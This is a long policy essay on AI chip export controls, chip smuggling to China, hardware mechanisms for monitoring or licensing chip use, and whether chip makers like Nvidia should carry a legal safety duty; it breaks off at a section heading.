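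Sellers now have to check their customers' customers too. Before shipping 5,000 chips to a cloud company in Oslo, for example, Nvidia is expected to obtain records of how that company checks its customers and whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns those customers. National Law Review explains that if the cloud company won't provide enough information, its refusal is a red flag that Nvidia must resolve before shipping. If a sale needs no licence, the seller must warn the buyer that a later change of use might require one.

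If the data centre takes on a large Chinese customer a year later, it has to apply for the licence. This division is sensible because by then the data centre controls the machines and knows who is paying. Data centres that already had such customers when the rule took effect have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports each month what it shipped and to whom. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that most sales to the United Arab Emirates now need a licence too.

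Parts of the rule might not survive a lawsuit. The Bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had also supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. The Bureau now claims that large-scale renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls assertions like this contestable. The Bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and may change the rule's text.

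### How well the checks work against smugglers

A typical smuggler sets up a shell company in a country such as Malaysia, imports the chips lawfully, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. The seller's paperwork for the first sale may look fine. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 at a time.

Nobody knows how many chips get past export controls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, cites an estimate of 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion in 2024. AI Frontiers puts the number in the tens of thousands a year. The Financial Times found that about $1 billion of Nvidia's chips reached China in three months of 2025.

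Prosecutors have brought charges over only a small part of this smuggling. The charges that TRT World reported in December 2025 concerned more than $160 million worth of Nvidia processors, or about 3% of the estimate for 2024 alone. The comparison is rough because investigations take years and there have been other cases. But even if the true figure is only a quarter of the estimate, no one has been charged over most of the smuggled chips.

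In November 2025, however, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. In October 2026 Nvidia described the diversion that authorities and journalists had found as insignificant compared with the computing power China already had.

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He also said that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them or would divert them, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*.

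Both statements could be true, because a seller can ask every question on the list, believe the answers and still supply a smuggler. This is a weakness of rules that depend on what the seller knows.

Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought Nvidia's chips. American authorities are investigating Megaspeed over suspected smuggling to China, and the company says it obeys export law. Huang testified that he learned of government investigations into Megaspeed in 2024, and that Nvidia's general counsel put it on the company's "no sell" list in June 2025. He also said Nvidia's own investigations had not led it to believe that Megaspeed was sending chips to China.

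The listing doesn't show that Nvidia knew of any smuggling, since a company may sensibly stop selling to a customer before it has proof. But the listing didn't bring back any chips Nvidia had already delivered.

Representative Brian Mast, who helped question Huang and Nvidia's general counsel in private that week, said the company probably had the controls of a video game chip maker, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). The government's work is also under scrutiny, and the Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17.

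Nvidia tightened its checks three days before the hearing. IANS reports that it will require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of chips for Commerce Department audits. Installing the software had been optional, and smugglers were unlikely to install it. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery and is looking outside the company for a chief compliance officer.

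The software covers just over 100,000 graphics processors so far, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia's chips supply as much computing power as about 12 million H100s, so those processors are a small part of what it has sold. Still, the announcement makes it hard to argue that a chip maker can't track its products after sale, since Nvidia now plans to do so for some customers without waiting for Congress.

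### Whom the export rules protect

The Bureau of Industry and Security's reasons for the November rule include the use of advanced AI models to develop weapons of mass destruction and to disrupt computer networks, which are close to the critical harms in SB 1047. But who needs a licence depends mainly on where a company has its headquarters, and the rule includes no test of what a model can do. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as a way to keep the best chips from America's "foremost enemy" (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

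The results can look odd to someone who cares mainly about dangerous models:

| Situation | What the export rules do |
|---|---|
| A dealer in Malaysia relabels 500 H100s and sends them to Shenzhen | Forbid it without a licence; a location check might reveal it |
| A Chinese weather service wants to rent 2,000 H100s in Singapore | Require a licence, however harmless the model |
| A Chinese online shop wants to rent 2,000 H100s in Singapore to recommend products | Exempt it, if the system does nothing else and the exemption is filed |
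| A start-up in Ohio buys 32,000 chips and trains a model with poor safeguards | Nothing |
| A criminal in Texas rents eight chips to run a stolen model | Nothing |

The shop's exemption is the only entry in the table where the use of the chips changes the answer. Officials decided that recommending shoes was not a threat to national security, and they rely on a filing to establish that the shop uses its chips for this.

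Export controls may still protect the public indirectly by reducing the number of organisations that can train a very large model, since some of those excluded might have been reckless or hostile. But an American developer that ignored every safety law in its state could buy as many chips as it could afford, and the export rules would not require Nvidia to ask about the developer's safeguards.

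## Could a chip report or limit what it is used for?

A location check can confirm that 5,000 chips are in Johor, but not what they are computing. Researchers have proposed several ways for a chip to reveal more about its work, or to stop working if its owner breaks a rule. These hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions built into a chip or its firmware that help check or enforce rules on its use.

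The mechanisms that concern use are at very different stages:

| Mechanism | What exists now | What is still only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation: a signed report of a chip's software | Signed proof that some Nvidia chips are genuine and correctly configured | Proof of what thousands of linked chips are training |
| Metering: counting a chip's computation | Counters that the owner can read | Counters that an outsider can trust |
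| Workload classification: telling training from other work | Research prototypes | Routine use across large data centres |
| Licences that expire | Intel processors with features that customers pay to unlock | AI chips that stop when a licence runs out |
| FlexHEG: a sealed enclosure that enforces agreed rules | Designs on paper | A working device |

### Attestation

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe attestation in roughly these steps:

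1. The chip holds a secret key, and the outsider who will check it (the verifier) has the matching public key.
2. A protected part of the chip calculates a fingerprint of the firmware. This is a short number that changes if anyone alters a single bit.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint with its secret key.
4. The verifier uses the public key to check the signature, and compares the fingerprint with that of an approved version.

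Nvidia already sells software, called Fleet Intelligence, that collects readings from a customer's chips and sends them to a cloud service Nvidia runs. On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, it also uses attestation to confirm that the parts are genuine and their configuration intact, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). These checks would help Nvidia notice altered firmware, but they would not show what the customer was training.

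To learn what a chip is being used for, the verifier would need a fingerprint of the training program, and somebody would have to read the program first. Even then, the same program could train a model on cookery books or on virology papers, so the data would need checking too. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a developer could prove it had left out a particular dataset, or had carried out a particular safety test, without handing over the data or the model. Researchers have not yet worked out how to do this reliably when each chip processes only part of the data.

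### Metering

A meter counts how much work a chip does. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that every Nvidia graphics processor since the Pascal generation has counters for power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities. Reading them once a second does not measurably slow the chip. But the owner controls the software that reads the counters, so a regulator would want the hardware itself to protect and sign the figures.

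One proposal is to count clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's circuits, because they are easy to track and relatively hard to tamper with. The count gives only an upper limit on the operations a chip performed, since the chip keeps ticking while it waits for data. If 32,000 chips ran for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed and performed 10²⁶ operations, their cycle count would be consistent with up to 2.5 × 10²⁶. Counting memory transfers as well would narrow the range.

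The regulator would also have to know which chips worked together. The 32,000 chips might have trained one large model or 32,000 small ones, and each meter could show the same total either way.

Accurate meters could help a developer show that it had *not* done something, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls verifying a "negative claim". If the declared jobs account for everything the meters recorded, no recorded computation is left over for a secret training run. The totals have to match closely, because an unexplained 6% of 10²⁶ operations would be enough to train a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens.

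### Telling training from other work

During training, chips repeat the same steps for every batch of examples, so their power use rises and falls in a regular pattern. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as keeping thousands of chips near full power for days or months, with sudden dips when many of them pause at once. Power use varies more randomly when chips run a finished model.

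*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured the current drawn by a single Nvidia H200, taking 930 five-second samples while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. The paper's classifier distinguished between training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The moment when the software updates the model's weights was especially easy to recognise.

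Rahman and Tajdari used the chips' own counters instead of a probe on nine types of Nvidia processor, and their classifier correctly classified 98.2% of ordinary workloads. But classifiers trained on consumer graphics cards often scored below 50% on data-centre chips, while those trained on one type of data-centre chip usually scored above 90% on another. A regulator would therefore have to keep collecting training examples as new chips came out.

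Very large runs could cause a different problem. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which builds on Gargiulo and Kulp's method, also uses five-second samples. It counts a sample as training only if it contains a complete optimiser step, in which the software updates the weights, and it leaves samples with only part of a step out of its detection rates. Suppose 16,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, train a model with 400 billion weights on batches of 16 million tokens. Each batch takes:

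(6 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 1.6 × 10⁷) ÷ (16,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6 seconds

Some five-second samples would miss the update. Longer recordings should solve this, but the problem shows that results from a test on one chip may not hold for 16,000 chips.

A regulator could also monitor the electricity meter for a whole building, which is much simpler than putting a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the meter's readings when one large training run shares the building with many smaller ones. The smaller runs' power use rises and falls in similar rhythms, which adds patterns that could be mistaken for those of the large run.

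*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that distinguishing between training and running a model may become less useful as developers get more out of computation done after training. The distinction already doesn't help against a criminal who runs a stolen model on eight chips, because even a perfect classifier would report that he was not training a model.

### Licences that expire

The mechanisms so far only report on a chip. An expiring licence would also limit what it can do:

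1. The issuer writes a licence for one chip's identification number, states how much computation it allows, numbers the licence and signs it.
2. The chip checks the signature and the identification number, and rejects any licence it has already used.
3. A meter counts the computation.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its owner gets a new licence.

A licence could limit a chip's use without the chip staying online or anyone sending it a command to stop. Secure Boot, a common feature of personal computers, already prevents a machine from starting if its firmware lacks a valid signature. Intel On Demand requires customers to buy licences to unlock some processor functions. O'Gara and colleagues describe research on licences for AI chips as early-stage.

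Infobae reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require such a licence to operate an advanced chip and make each chip verify its licence before connecting. This would go well beyond the Chip Security Act, which wouldn't let officials switch chips off.

Foster has wanted this for some time. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported his plan to stop unlicensed chips from starting, and noted that this would be technically harder than checking their location. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Foster (2025) said an owner might renew each licence every six months, and the chip would check a trusted internal timer whenever it started. He said Nvidia's modules already contained such a timer, but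 the chips would also need a secure start-up process that nobody could bypass.

He also saw licence renewal as a way to enforce reporting rules. If the owner of a large group of chips stopped telling the authorities what it was doing with them, the authorities could raise the matter when the licence came up for renewal. Export rules do not give them this power over a careless American start-up.

Foster suggested splitting the key used to issue licences among six countries, so that any four could issue one, because he did not want the American president to decide alone who could run AI chips. A standard way to do this treats the key as the height at which a cubic curve crosses the vertical axis. Each country gets a different point on the curve. Four points determine a cubic, so any four countries can work out the key, but three cannot, because infinitely many cubics pass through three points.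 The system would still work if two countries dropped out, but any three could block a licence by refusing to take part.

### A sealed box with its own referee

The most ambitious proposal is FlexHEG, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British government research agency ARIA, sets out the design. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip and a small second processor. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the second processor would monitor every instruction and data transfer, so that it could prove what the chip did or stop the chip from breaking an agreed rule.

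A rule limiting a chip's use might cap the number of operations in a training run, limit the size of the dataset or restrict the model's design. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers three ways to add a system that enforces such rules: building it into new chips, adding parts to existing chips, and reusing the component that connects a chip to the network.

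However, someone has to turn each rule into something the second processor can check. This is fairly easy for "no more than 10²⁵ operations", but a processor can't measure compliance with "take reasonable care to avoid critical harm". The enclosure also has to keep a determined owner out and still let heat escape from a very hot chip.

FlexHEG was still at an early design stage in April 2026, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives hardware-enabled monitoring its lowest readiness grade, for technology without even a working prototype. The classifiers tested in 2026 are progress on one part of the problem, but not a complete system for enforcing rules.

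An owner with enough money, skill and time alone with the hardware might defeat any of these mechanisms. The mechanisms should work best on companies that would lose a lot if caught cheating.

### Mostly false alarms

Suppose a compute provider's customers run 10,000 jobs, and 10 of these are large training runs that the customers should have declared but didn't. A classifier is right 99% of the time about both kinds of job. It produces:

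true alarms = 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

false alarms = 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

So only about one alarm in 11 is real, because there are so many more innocent jobs for the classifier to get wrong.

On ordinary workloads, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Repeating the calculation with these measured rates gives the provider about 10 true alarms and 306 false ones. If an inspector needed a day to investigate each alarm, this would take more than a working year.

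In practice, many of the other 9,990 jobs would be small training runs that customers had no duty to declare, and the classifier would correctly label them as training. The provider therefore has to consider size too. If only 200 of the 10,000 jobs use thousands of chips, including the 10 undeclared runs, the provider could check just those 200. With 99% accuracy, the classifier would then produce about 10 true alarms and two false ones.

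Running the same check twice would cut the 100 false alarms to one only if its mistakes were independent. A weather program that looks like training on Monday will probably look like training on Tuesday, so a second check would help less than that.

### A large run isn't necessarily a dangerous one

Even when an alarm is correct, the inspector learns only that somebody is training a large model. Suppose two developers each train a chatbot with 10²⁶ operations. One removes virology papers from the data and tests the model thoroughly, while the other does neither. Their meter readings and power use could look the same.

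To judge the danger, the inspector would need answers to other questions:

- Can the model help someone break into a water company or grow a pathogen?
- Do its safeguards still work when a skilled person tries to get around them?
- Who can copy the weights or retrain the model?
- Is the model that people are using the one that the evaluators tested?

Outside evaluators would have to test the model to answer the first two questions and examine the developer's security to answer the third. Hardware could help with the last one. An evaluator could record a fingerprint of the model's weights, and the chips running the model could later attest to whether the fingerprint still matched. If the developer had retrained the model, the fingerprint would change, which would show that the model needed new tests but not that it had become more dangerous.

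O'Gara and colleagues add that secure hardware might let auditors test a model without seeing its weights, which could make developers more willing to cooperate. But Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to outside evaluations of models, so a legislature could require them years before most chips have trustworthy meters.

### The dispute over back doors

In July 2025 China's cyber regulator questioned Nvidia about "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. The regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely, according to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025).

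Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., replied in a company blog post in August, MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports. The post appeared in English and Chinese and also addressed American lawmakers who were considering tracking requirements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

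NVIDIA said in its post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips had none of these and shouldn't have them. It called built-in controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", and pointed out that hospital scanners and air-traffic radar use its processors. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

Nvidia's best argument is that such controls create a single point of failure. Someone who stole the key for issuing licences could license every smuggled chip, and someone who disabled the issuer for long enough could stop chips that hospitals and power companies relied on. Splitting the key among several countries would make it harder to steal, and six-month licences would give the issuer time to recover, but neither removes the risk. A published licensing scheme wouldn't be a secret back door, though customers might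 still object to remote control of their chips.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that software for checking a chip's location couldn't disable the chip or monitor its work. This is a good defence of location checks, but not of licences, which are meant to stop chips from working, or classifiers, which are meant to reveal something about the work.

Nvidia's blog post supported monitoring software that customers know about and agree to. Since then, the company has made its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for some overseas cloud companies, so they must agree to it as a condition of doing business. This requirement is consistent with Nvidia's opposition to kill switches because the software only reads data from the chips.

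### Secrecy, surveillance and foreign buyers

Developers might fear that a monitor would expose their trade secrets. Rahman and Tajdari's counters do not read the developer's program, data or weights, but physical measurements can still reveal a lot. Rahman and Tajdari cite earlier research that worked out the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around the graphics processor's power cable. It would be safer to analyse detailed measurements inside the data centre and send the regulator only the result. Even a result that said only "training" or "not training" might interest a rival who wanted to know when the next model was coming.

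The risk of state surveillance is harder to address technically. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use these mechanisms to monitor citizens and suppress legitimate activity. Restricting the mechanisms to very large groups of chips would exempt most researchers and small companies. But a government that could stop a company's chips by refusing to renew a licence for an unsafe model could also refuse because it disliked the company's politics. Foster's split key would make it harder for a single government to do this, if enough of the other countries were willing to overrule it.

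Foreign customers might also buy elsewhere. Nvidia got $17 billion, or 13% of its revenue, from China in the financial year that ended in January 2025, according to Reuters. The regulator's questions suggest that just discussing such controls can damage trust.

In reply, O'Gara and colleagues argue that these mechanisms could increase sales. If officials could see how a Malaysian data centre used its chips, they would have less reason to restrict exports to Malaysia. But O'Gara and colleagues concede that officials might need to be extremely confident before removing existing controls. Nvidia would bear a definite cost for a benefit that depended on a later government decision.

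### How long it would take to reach most chips

O'Gara and colleagues expect that major changes to a chip's design could take several years to reach production. After that, the new chips would have to outnumber the old ones, which could happen quite quickly. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the world's AI computing power will grow tenfold in two years. If every new chip had the mechanism and no old ones were retired, then after *t* years:

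share of computing power with the mechanism = 1 − 10^(−*t*/2)

The mechanism's share of the world's AI computing power would pass half after about seven months and reach 90% after two years. If computing power only doubled each year, it would take one year to reach half and 3.3 years to reach 90%. So if the design took three years, the mechanism would cover most of the world's AI computing power about four years after the decision to build it. Covering most individual chips would take longer, because new chips are faster than old ones, so fewer of them are needed to provide the same computing power.

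Firmware and other software could reach existing chips much sooner, but only if owners installed them. About a year after Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, it covered only a small share of the company's chips.

Old chips would remain a problem even once they were a small minority. If the total number of chips grew tenfold, Nvidia's existing chips (equivalent to about 12 million H100s) might make up less than a tenth of it, but they would still be enough for about 375 training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. Anyone who wanted to avoid the new mechanism could look for second-hand chips.

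## Should chip makers carry a safety duty, and what form could it take?

Most people who want chip makers to do more about harmful AI ask them to choose their customers carefully or keep track of their chips. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, wanted the American government to limit sales of Nvidia's AI chips to customers who promise to use them ethically (TechCentral, *Google DeepMind founder wants US to enforce AI standards*, 2023). The sponsors of the Chip Security Act want makers to track exported chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects AI much cleverer than people to wipe out humanity, has drafted a treaty that would put inspectors in data centres. None of these proposals relies on testing chips before shipment to prevent misuse. The American rule on H200 chips for China requires a laboratory test, but only to confirm that the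 chips are no more powerful than the licence application states.

### The case for a duty

A duty on chip makers would be fairly easy to enforce because there are few of them, and the institute's treaty relies on this. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) consider it feasible to monitor chip production because the supply chain is narrow and hard to copy in secret.

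Chip makers can also afford to pay damages. If a start-up with $50 million does $500 million of damage, its victims can recover at most a tenth of their losses from it. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that liability beyond what a company has also gives it no further reason to take care, because it can't lose more than it has. Nvidia's revenue was about $130 billion in the financial year ending January 2025. That is a reason to make Nvidia compensate the victims, but it doesn't show that Nvidia could have prevented the damage.

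A better argument is that chip makers deal directly with some very large buyers and sometimes notice that something is wrong. Nvidia sent people to check its shipments to Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation for smuggling, and Megaspeed blocked some of the checks. Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed did not want every box inspected, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia was in a better position to suspect this than any government inspector or AI developer.

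Senator Tim Scott, who chaired the hearing, asked whether such companies could be "entrusted with America's most sensitive technology without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott was worried about China, but his question also applies to a reckless buyer in the United States.

Some developers are also hard to control directly. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that some may take too few precautions, and that competition may then push others to do the same. A developer may be abroad, anonymous or nearly bankrupt, whereas Nvidia is based in California and has a great deal to lose. Van der Merwe and colleagues say liability might also be useful for governing chip makers and compute providers, but they don't argue for a duty on chip makers and leave the details to later work.

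### The case against

Chip makers reply that they can't track their chips far enough after selling them. Huang told senators that the smuggling happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". He also wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his argument is stronger for misuse than for smuggling. To check for smuggling, a chip maker can at least send somebody to count boxes, but it would learn nothing that way about the model the chips will train.

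It is also hard to say where the duty should end. If selling a chip to a careless developer is enough to make Nvidia responsible, the same reasoning could also apply to TSMC, which fabricated the chip, Micron, which made the memory, and the company that supplies the data centre's electricity. The power company has more control over a working data centre than Nvidia does, because it can cut off the power. It would be odd to give Nvidia a duty and exempt the power company merely because Nvidia's product sounds closer to AI.

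Discussions of AI liability tend to focus on parties further down the supply chain than chip makers. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* lists the model's maker, the cloud provider, the company that customised and deployed the system, and the user as parties that might share responsibility. The list doesn't include chip makers. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to harm. By that standard, a chip maker might also deserve a share if it chose to supply a buyer it had good reason to distrust.

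Another objection is that a duty would raise prices and send customers to foreign makers. Nvidia made a similar argument against the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have put American buyers ahead of foreign ones. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Senate passes bill that forces AI chipmakers to prioritize sales* quotes Nvidia as saying the bill would "restrict competition worldwide". Some of the loss has already happened for other reasons. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026, but has told investors not to expect any revenue from there. A safety duty would therefore matter more for sales to countries such as Malaysia or Brazil, where a buyer who disliked the questions might try Huawei.

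Liability could also lead companies to avoid looking for risks. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models. Chip makers might react the same way. If Nvidia became liable whenever it knew that a customer was dangerous, its lawyers might prefer that it not investigate its customers. A good rule would have to punish companies that fail to investigate and protect those that investigate and report what they find.

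### If developers answer for misuse, why not chip makers?

Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a company that releases a powerful model without checking how people might misuse it. A criminal then uses the model to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. They think the developer could plausibly be liable under existing law. Someone who wants a duty on chip makers could argue that if a developer has to consider what strangers might do with its model, it seems only fair that a chip maker should do the same for its chips.

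The comparison looks different once one asks what each company could have done:

| | Developer | Compute provider | Chip maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it know? | The data, the training method and the test results | Who is paying, for how many chips and for how long | Who ordered the chips, how many, and where they are supposed to go |
| What can it control? | The model's behaviour, its safeguards and its release | Whether the customer can keep using the machines | Whether to sell, and usually little afterwards |
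| What can it test before the harm? | Whether the model helps with an attack | Roughly what type of computation is running | Whether the chip works |

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil distinguishes AI models from guns. Nobody knows how to make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas developers are already building safeguards that allow good uses of a model and block some bad ones. A chip is more like a gun in this respect, because Nvidia can't make one that multiplies matrices for a weather service but not for a criminal.

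Chip makers' loss of control over their chips after the sale is a weaker excuse for not testing them. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't get them back either, and most people would still expect it to have tested the model first. The important difference is that the developer's test could have revealed the danger, while no test of the chip could have.

If a company must take the precautions that it could reasonably have known would help, developers and chip makers have different duties. A developer would have to test its model, add safeguards and think about the release. A chip maker would have to make sound chips and pay attention to its buyers. It would have to do much more if it helped to design the model, as would Google when it trains a model on its own chips.

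The consistency argument is more persuasive for compute providers. They know less about the model than developers do, but they can watch a customer's use of the machines grow and stop it.

### What would a $10 test have to achieve?

A chip maker can't excuse skipping a precaution just by saying that none of its rivals takes it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) recounts a 1932 case in which a tugboat breached its duty of care by sailing without a working radio receiver, even though few tugboats had one. Learned Hand, the judge in that case, later suggested that a company should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent.

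Suppose chip makers sell 5 million AI chips a year, and a new safety test costs $10 per chip. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance each year of an AI disaster that does $10 billion of damage. These numbers are invented, but they make the calculation easy:

cost of testing = 5,000,000 × $10 = $50 million a year

expected harm = 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million a year

share of the risk that the test must remove = 50 ÷ 100 = 50%

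The test is worth its cost only if it removes more than half of the risk. If the disaster would come from misuse, the test removes none of the risk, because a chip gets the same result whether it is going to a criminal or a weather service. The $50 million would then be wasted, and even a test that cost ten cents per chip would waste $500,000.

$10 billion may be far too low an estimate of the harm from the worst disasters. If the harm were $1 trillion, the expected harm would be $10 billion a year, and a precaution that cost $50 million would only have to remove 0.5% of the risk to justify its cost. This is a good reason to accept expensive precautions that reduce the risk slightly, but not ones that don't reduce it at all.

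The same test might pay for itself as ordinary quality control. If Google's estimate of 5,000 defective chips per million holds generally, the 5 million chips include 25,000 that the factory should have rejected. A test that caught half of them would cost $4,000 per defective chip found. That may be worth the price to a customer whose training run stops whenever one of thousands of chips fails.

Higher prices are a weak objection to such a test. Scher and colleagues put the cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. If the test added $10 per chip, the price would rise by about 0.03%.

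### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should often make the "cheapest cost avoider" pay for an accident, meaning whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost, even if someone else seems more to blame. If a railway can prevent collisions at a crossing with a $20,000 barrier, while farmers would have to spend $200,000 rerouting their roads, there is a good case for making the railway liable, because it will then buy the barrier to save itself money.

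The same method can be applied to AI with some more invented numbers, again starting from an expected harm of $100 million a year:

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Expected harm prevented | Cost per $1 of harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers test models and add safeguards | $20 million | $50 million | $0.40 |
| Compute providers check large customers | $5 million | $10 million | $0.50 |
| Chip makers vet large buyers | $4 million | $5 million | $0.80 |
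| Chip makers test every chip for "safety" | $50 million | None from misuse | No amount is enough |

Developers are the cheapest cost avoiders here. Vetting by chip makers is also worthwhile if nobody else acts, but it may not be once developers do their part. If developers have already halved the expected harm to $50 million, and vetting prevents 5% of what is left, it costs $4 million and prevents $2.5 million of harm.

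That calculation assumes vetting is equally good at stopping every kind of developer. It may be better at stopping careless or secretive ones, who are also the least likely to test their models. In that case, vetting could still prevent most of the original $5 million of harm. So a duty on chip makers makes sense mainly if it catches people the rules on developers miss.

The law professor Reinier Kraakman studied a related idea called gatekeeper liability. A gatekeeper is a company that can stop somebody else's wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate, such as a bank that turns away a fraudster or a distributor that stops supplying a corrupt pharmacy. Making gatekeepers liable works best when:

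- the wrongdoer has little fear of punishment
- the gatekeeper can recognise wrongdoing at a reasonable cost
- the wrongdoer can't easily go to somebody else

A bankrupt start-up or a criminal group may well meet the first condition. The last depends on how many chips a developer needs, since very few places can supply 32,000 but eight can be rented almost anywhere. Chip makers do worst on recognising wrongdoing, because dangerous and harmless developers may place identical orders.

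A compute provider is usually a better gatekeeper than a chip maker because it can still shut off a customer's access if it notices a problem weeks later. The chip maker mostly decides once, before delivery.

A chip maker may keep a little influence over its chips through repairs and support. Nvidia said in March 2026 that it gives no service or support to diverted systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*. The statement followed charges against a co-founder of Super Micro, which builds servers with Nvidia's chips, over alleged smuggling to China. Withholding repairs would inconvenience a smuggler with 10,000 chips, but it wouldn't disable the ones that still worked.

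### Five forms a duty could take

A legislature would have to decide when a duty applies, what it requires, who checks, and when a chip maker has done enough. Lawyers call the last of these a safe harbour, which protects a company that meets stated conditions from penalties for certain things that go wrong afterwards. Here is one way to set out five possible duties, with 1,000 chips as an example figure.

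| Duty | Trigger | Standard | Who verifies? | Safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified integrity | The maker starts selling a new data-centre chip or firmware version | The chip passes listed tests, resists listed attacks and stays below a stated rate of silent faults | An independent laboratory, using samples and customers' fault records | No fine for a fault that the best available test would have missed, if the maker reports it and offers a remedy promptly |
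| Stated assumptions of use | A sale large enough for a big training run | A manual lists conditions that somebody can check, and the law says who must meet each one | An auditor at the data centre | The maker doesn't answer for a condition that the buyer broke, unless it knew |
| Buyer vetting | A buyer's orders reach the power of 1,000 H100s in a year, including second-hand chips | The seller confirms the buyer's owner, site, power supply and resale plans, and reports suspicions it can't resolve | A regulator, using audits and test orders | No penalty for a sale that the seller honestly checked, recorded and, if necessary, reported or refused |
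| Built-in reporting | The maker sells a chip designed after a set date | The chip gives signed reports of its identity and location and, in large groups, of how much it computes | Inspectors who compare the reports with site visits | The maker doesn't answer for an owner who defeats an approved mechanism |
| Liability with insurance | Harm above a stated sum | The maker pays if it was careless or, in a stricter version, even if it was careful | Courts, with insurers checking beforehand | A limit on what the maker pays, if it keeps the required insurance |

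#### Certified integrity

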